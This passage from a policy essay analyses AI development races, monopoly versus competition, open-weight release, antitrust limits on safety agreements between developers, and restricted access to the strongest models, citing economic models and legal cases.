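The danger depends heavily on there being only one prize. Companies selling chatbots can share a market for years, and one that releases a faulty product may lose customers to a more careful rival. The model fits a race for a decisive strategic advantage better than it fits the chatbot market.

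A company's incentive to be careful also depends on who suffers from an accident. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers pay more and move more slowly, but only careless ones risk a disaster that wipes out their own gains, so companies have a selfish reason to be careful. Liability law can move the real world closer to this case for accidents small enough that a company can pay for the damage, but not for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over.

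*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion than Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice*. In its model, a catastrophe hurts a player equally whoever causes it, so players ignore it when deciding whether to go first, and they race however terrible it would be. In the earlier paper, a team that takes precautions can at least make the outcome safer by winning.

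*Against racing to AGI* questions whether racing is in a developer's or country's interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. Evidence on how people behave is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led human participants to make unsafe development choices in a game. A simplified game can't show what a company's board would do, but it suggests that developers who are behind need watching as well as the leaders.

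Adding developers also raises the chance that at least one will be reckless, even if most are careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each developer has an independent 5 percent chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 14 percent with three developers and 64 percent with twenty.

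Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models an industry like today's, in which three laboratories divide their computing power between customers, safety and research on stronger models. If they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, the transition would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4 percent. The contest for commercial leadership explains most of the difference, so the profits that Goldstein and Salib value as a spur to innovation also make the race dangerous.

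The 75 percent and the 18 months are assumptions taken from a scenario, so the results show how the incentives work rather than how likely a catastrophe is. The common rule is also extreme, since Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that each laboratory would put about 0.06 percent of its computing power into research on stronger models, compared with 50 percent in the race. Halving research would delay the end of the period by only four months, because computing power keeps growing.

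### Whether a monopolist would be safer

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a team with no rivals always chooses complete safety, because the only reason to skimp on safety is to beat a rival. A real monopolist has other reasons to skimp, since safety work costs money, investors are impatient, and most of the damage from a disaster would fall on other people.

Suppose a monopolist worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model before it finishes testing. Doing so adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would destroy the company and cost everyone else $10 trillion. The company's expected loss is $10 billion, so it profits from releasing early, but the expected cost to everyone else is $100 billion.

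Competition can also improve safety where customers can see the difference. Narechania and Sitaraman give the example of a company that dominates software for diagnosing cancer and could spend less on accuracy because hospitals would have no good alternative. They also worry that an error in the only available model could do great harm in an emergency such as a pandemic.

A monopolist would also be harder to check. An inspector with only one developer to study can't compare its test results with a rival's, and staff who object to its methods have no similar company to move to. A government that depends on the company's model may hesitate to shut it down. But regulators can watch one company more closely than twenty. A monopoly would remove the pressure to beat a rival, which is an advantage in the most dangerous races, but it wouldn't give the company a reason to protect everyone else.

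### Open-weight models

Releasing a model's weights is good for competition. ICLE quotes Susan Athey as saying that two or three good open models could be enough to constrain closed ones.

Narechania and Sitaraman are more sceptical, because companies that offer open models still need chips and cloud computing from a few suppliers. A large company can also use openness to strengthen its position, as Google did with Android.

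The main safety problem with open release is that a developer can't take the weights back. If a company finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, it can block some requests or withdraw the model. But once thousands of people have copied an open model, they can remove its safeguards and keep using it. Korinek and Vipra conclude that open release would no longer be feasible for models that pose severe risks.

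Gan nevertheless finds that openness could slow the race if every laboratory immediately published its research on stronger models. No laboratory could get ahead, so none would gain by rushing. Each would also bear the full danger added by its own research, because that research would advance everyone. This finding concerns openness about methods, and the openness has to be complete. In practice, developers publish late and keep their best ideas secret, and whatever they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

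A delayed release is a reasonable compromise for most models. Developers could test a model in closed use for some months, then release the weights if no serious danger had appeared. Cheap competitors would still be available, though they would lag behind the frontier. For a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, a delay helps only if it gives the world time to prepare a defence.

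### Safety agreements between developers

If every team would gain from an enforceable promise to be careful, developers could try to make one. But competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined this tension in "AI & Antitrust" (2021), mainly under European law. They considered forms of cooperation such as sharing exceptional profits and OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project was close to building AGI first. They argued that some of this cooperation could break the law but that careful design would reduce the risk.

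European law allows an agreement that restricts competition if it brings technical or economic benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Developers could probably agree on a common test for dangerous abilities, or warn each other about a new way to bypass their safeguards. An agreement to delay new models would be far harder to defend, because customers would lose the competition that improves the product.

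A car industry case shows which kinds of cooperation between competitors the European Commission punishes and which it accepts. In July 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other cooperation, such as discussing quality standards for the cleaning fluid. AI companies could similarly misuse safety talks to agree to do only the minimum.

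American law gives safety even less weight as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful.

Official guidance since 2021 has helped only a little. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines give companies some freedom to set sustainability standards together if participation is voluntary and anyone may exceed the standard. Similar rules could be useful for AI safety tests, although the guidelines weren't written for them. In December 2024 the American authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less certainty.

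On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. According to Gan, it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Omitting a speed limit avoids the kind of agreement most likely to break antitrust law. But in Gan's model the race then continues, and even making every laboratory spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would cut the risk only from 75 to 54 percent.

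One company can't solve the problem by slowing down on its own, because its rivals slow down only partly. A law that sets the same limit for every company would work better. Companies would not need to make an agreement among themselves, and the law could bind those that refused to sign one. Binding developers in other countries would require a treaty.

### Restricted access to the strongest models

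A developer can also reduce the danger by giving its strongest model only to selected customers. But the OECD's June 2026 brief lists such selective access as a possible form of foreclosure, and says it can favour large companies in cloud computing, operating systems, cybersecurity and services such as finance.

The OECD says early partnerships can make switching harder and give the chosen companies an "undue competitive advantage". Its example, in footnote 4, is Anthropic, which released its Mythos models only to a select group of companies for cybersecurity reasons.

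The safety reason is serious because a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. If the companies behind widely used software get the model first, they can repair flaws before criminals find them, which protects all their users. But early access may also give a large bank a better assistant than its small rivals can buy. The footnote identifies a competitive harm but doesn't show that Anthropic should have acted differently, because it contains no assessment of the risk of a wider release.

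Developers have favoured some customers without such a strong reason. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to companies including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, which put those companies' competitors at a disadvantage.

American courts probably wouldn't object to a restricted release. Under the test Slawson describes, a developer that has never sold the model to a rival isn't ending an earlier relationship, and preventing cyberattacks is an obvious legitimate purpose. A regulator would do better to set conditions than to ban the practice. The developer could publish its criteria for access, admit small companies and public bodies that meet them, limit early users to repairing software, and set a date for reviewing the restriction. An outside body should assess the danger, because the developer profits from both the model and its scarcity.

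While Anthropic restricts a model for outsiders, its own researchers can use it to build the next one. Requiring equal treatment of customers would not remove that advantage, and giving rivals the same access would speed up their research too. If the danger is real, the consistent policy is to limit the developer's own use as well, for instance by requiring outside approval before it lets the model run AI research with little supervision.
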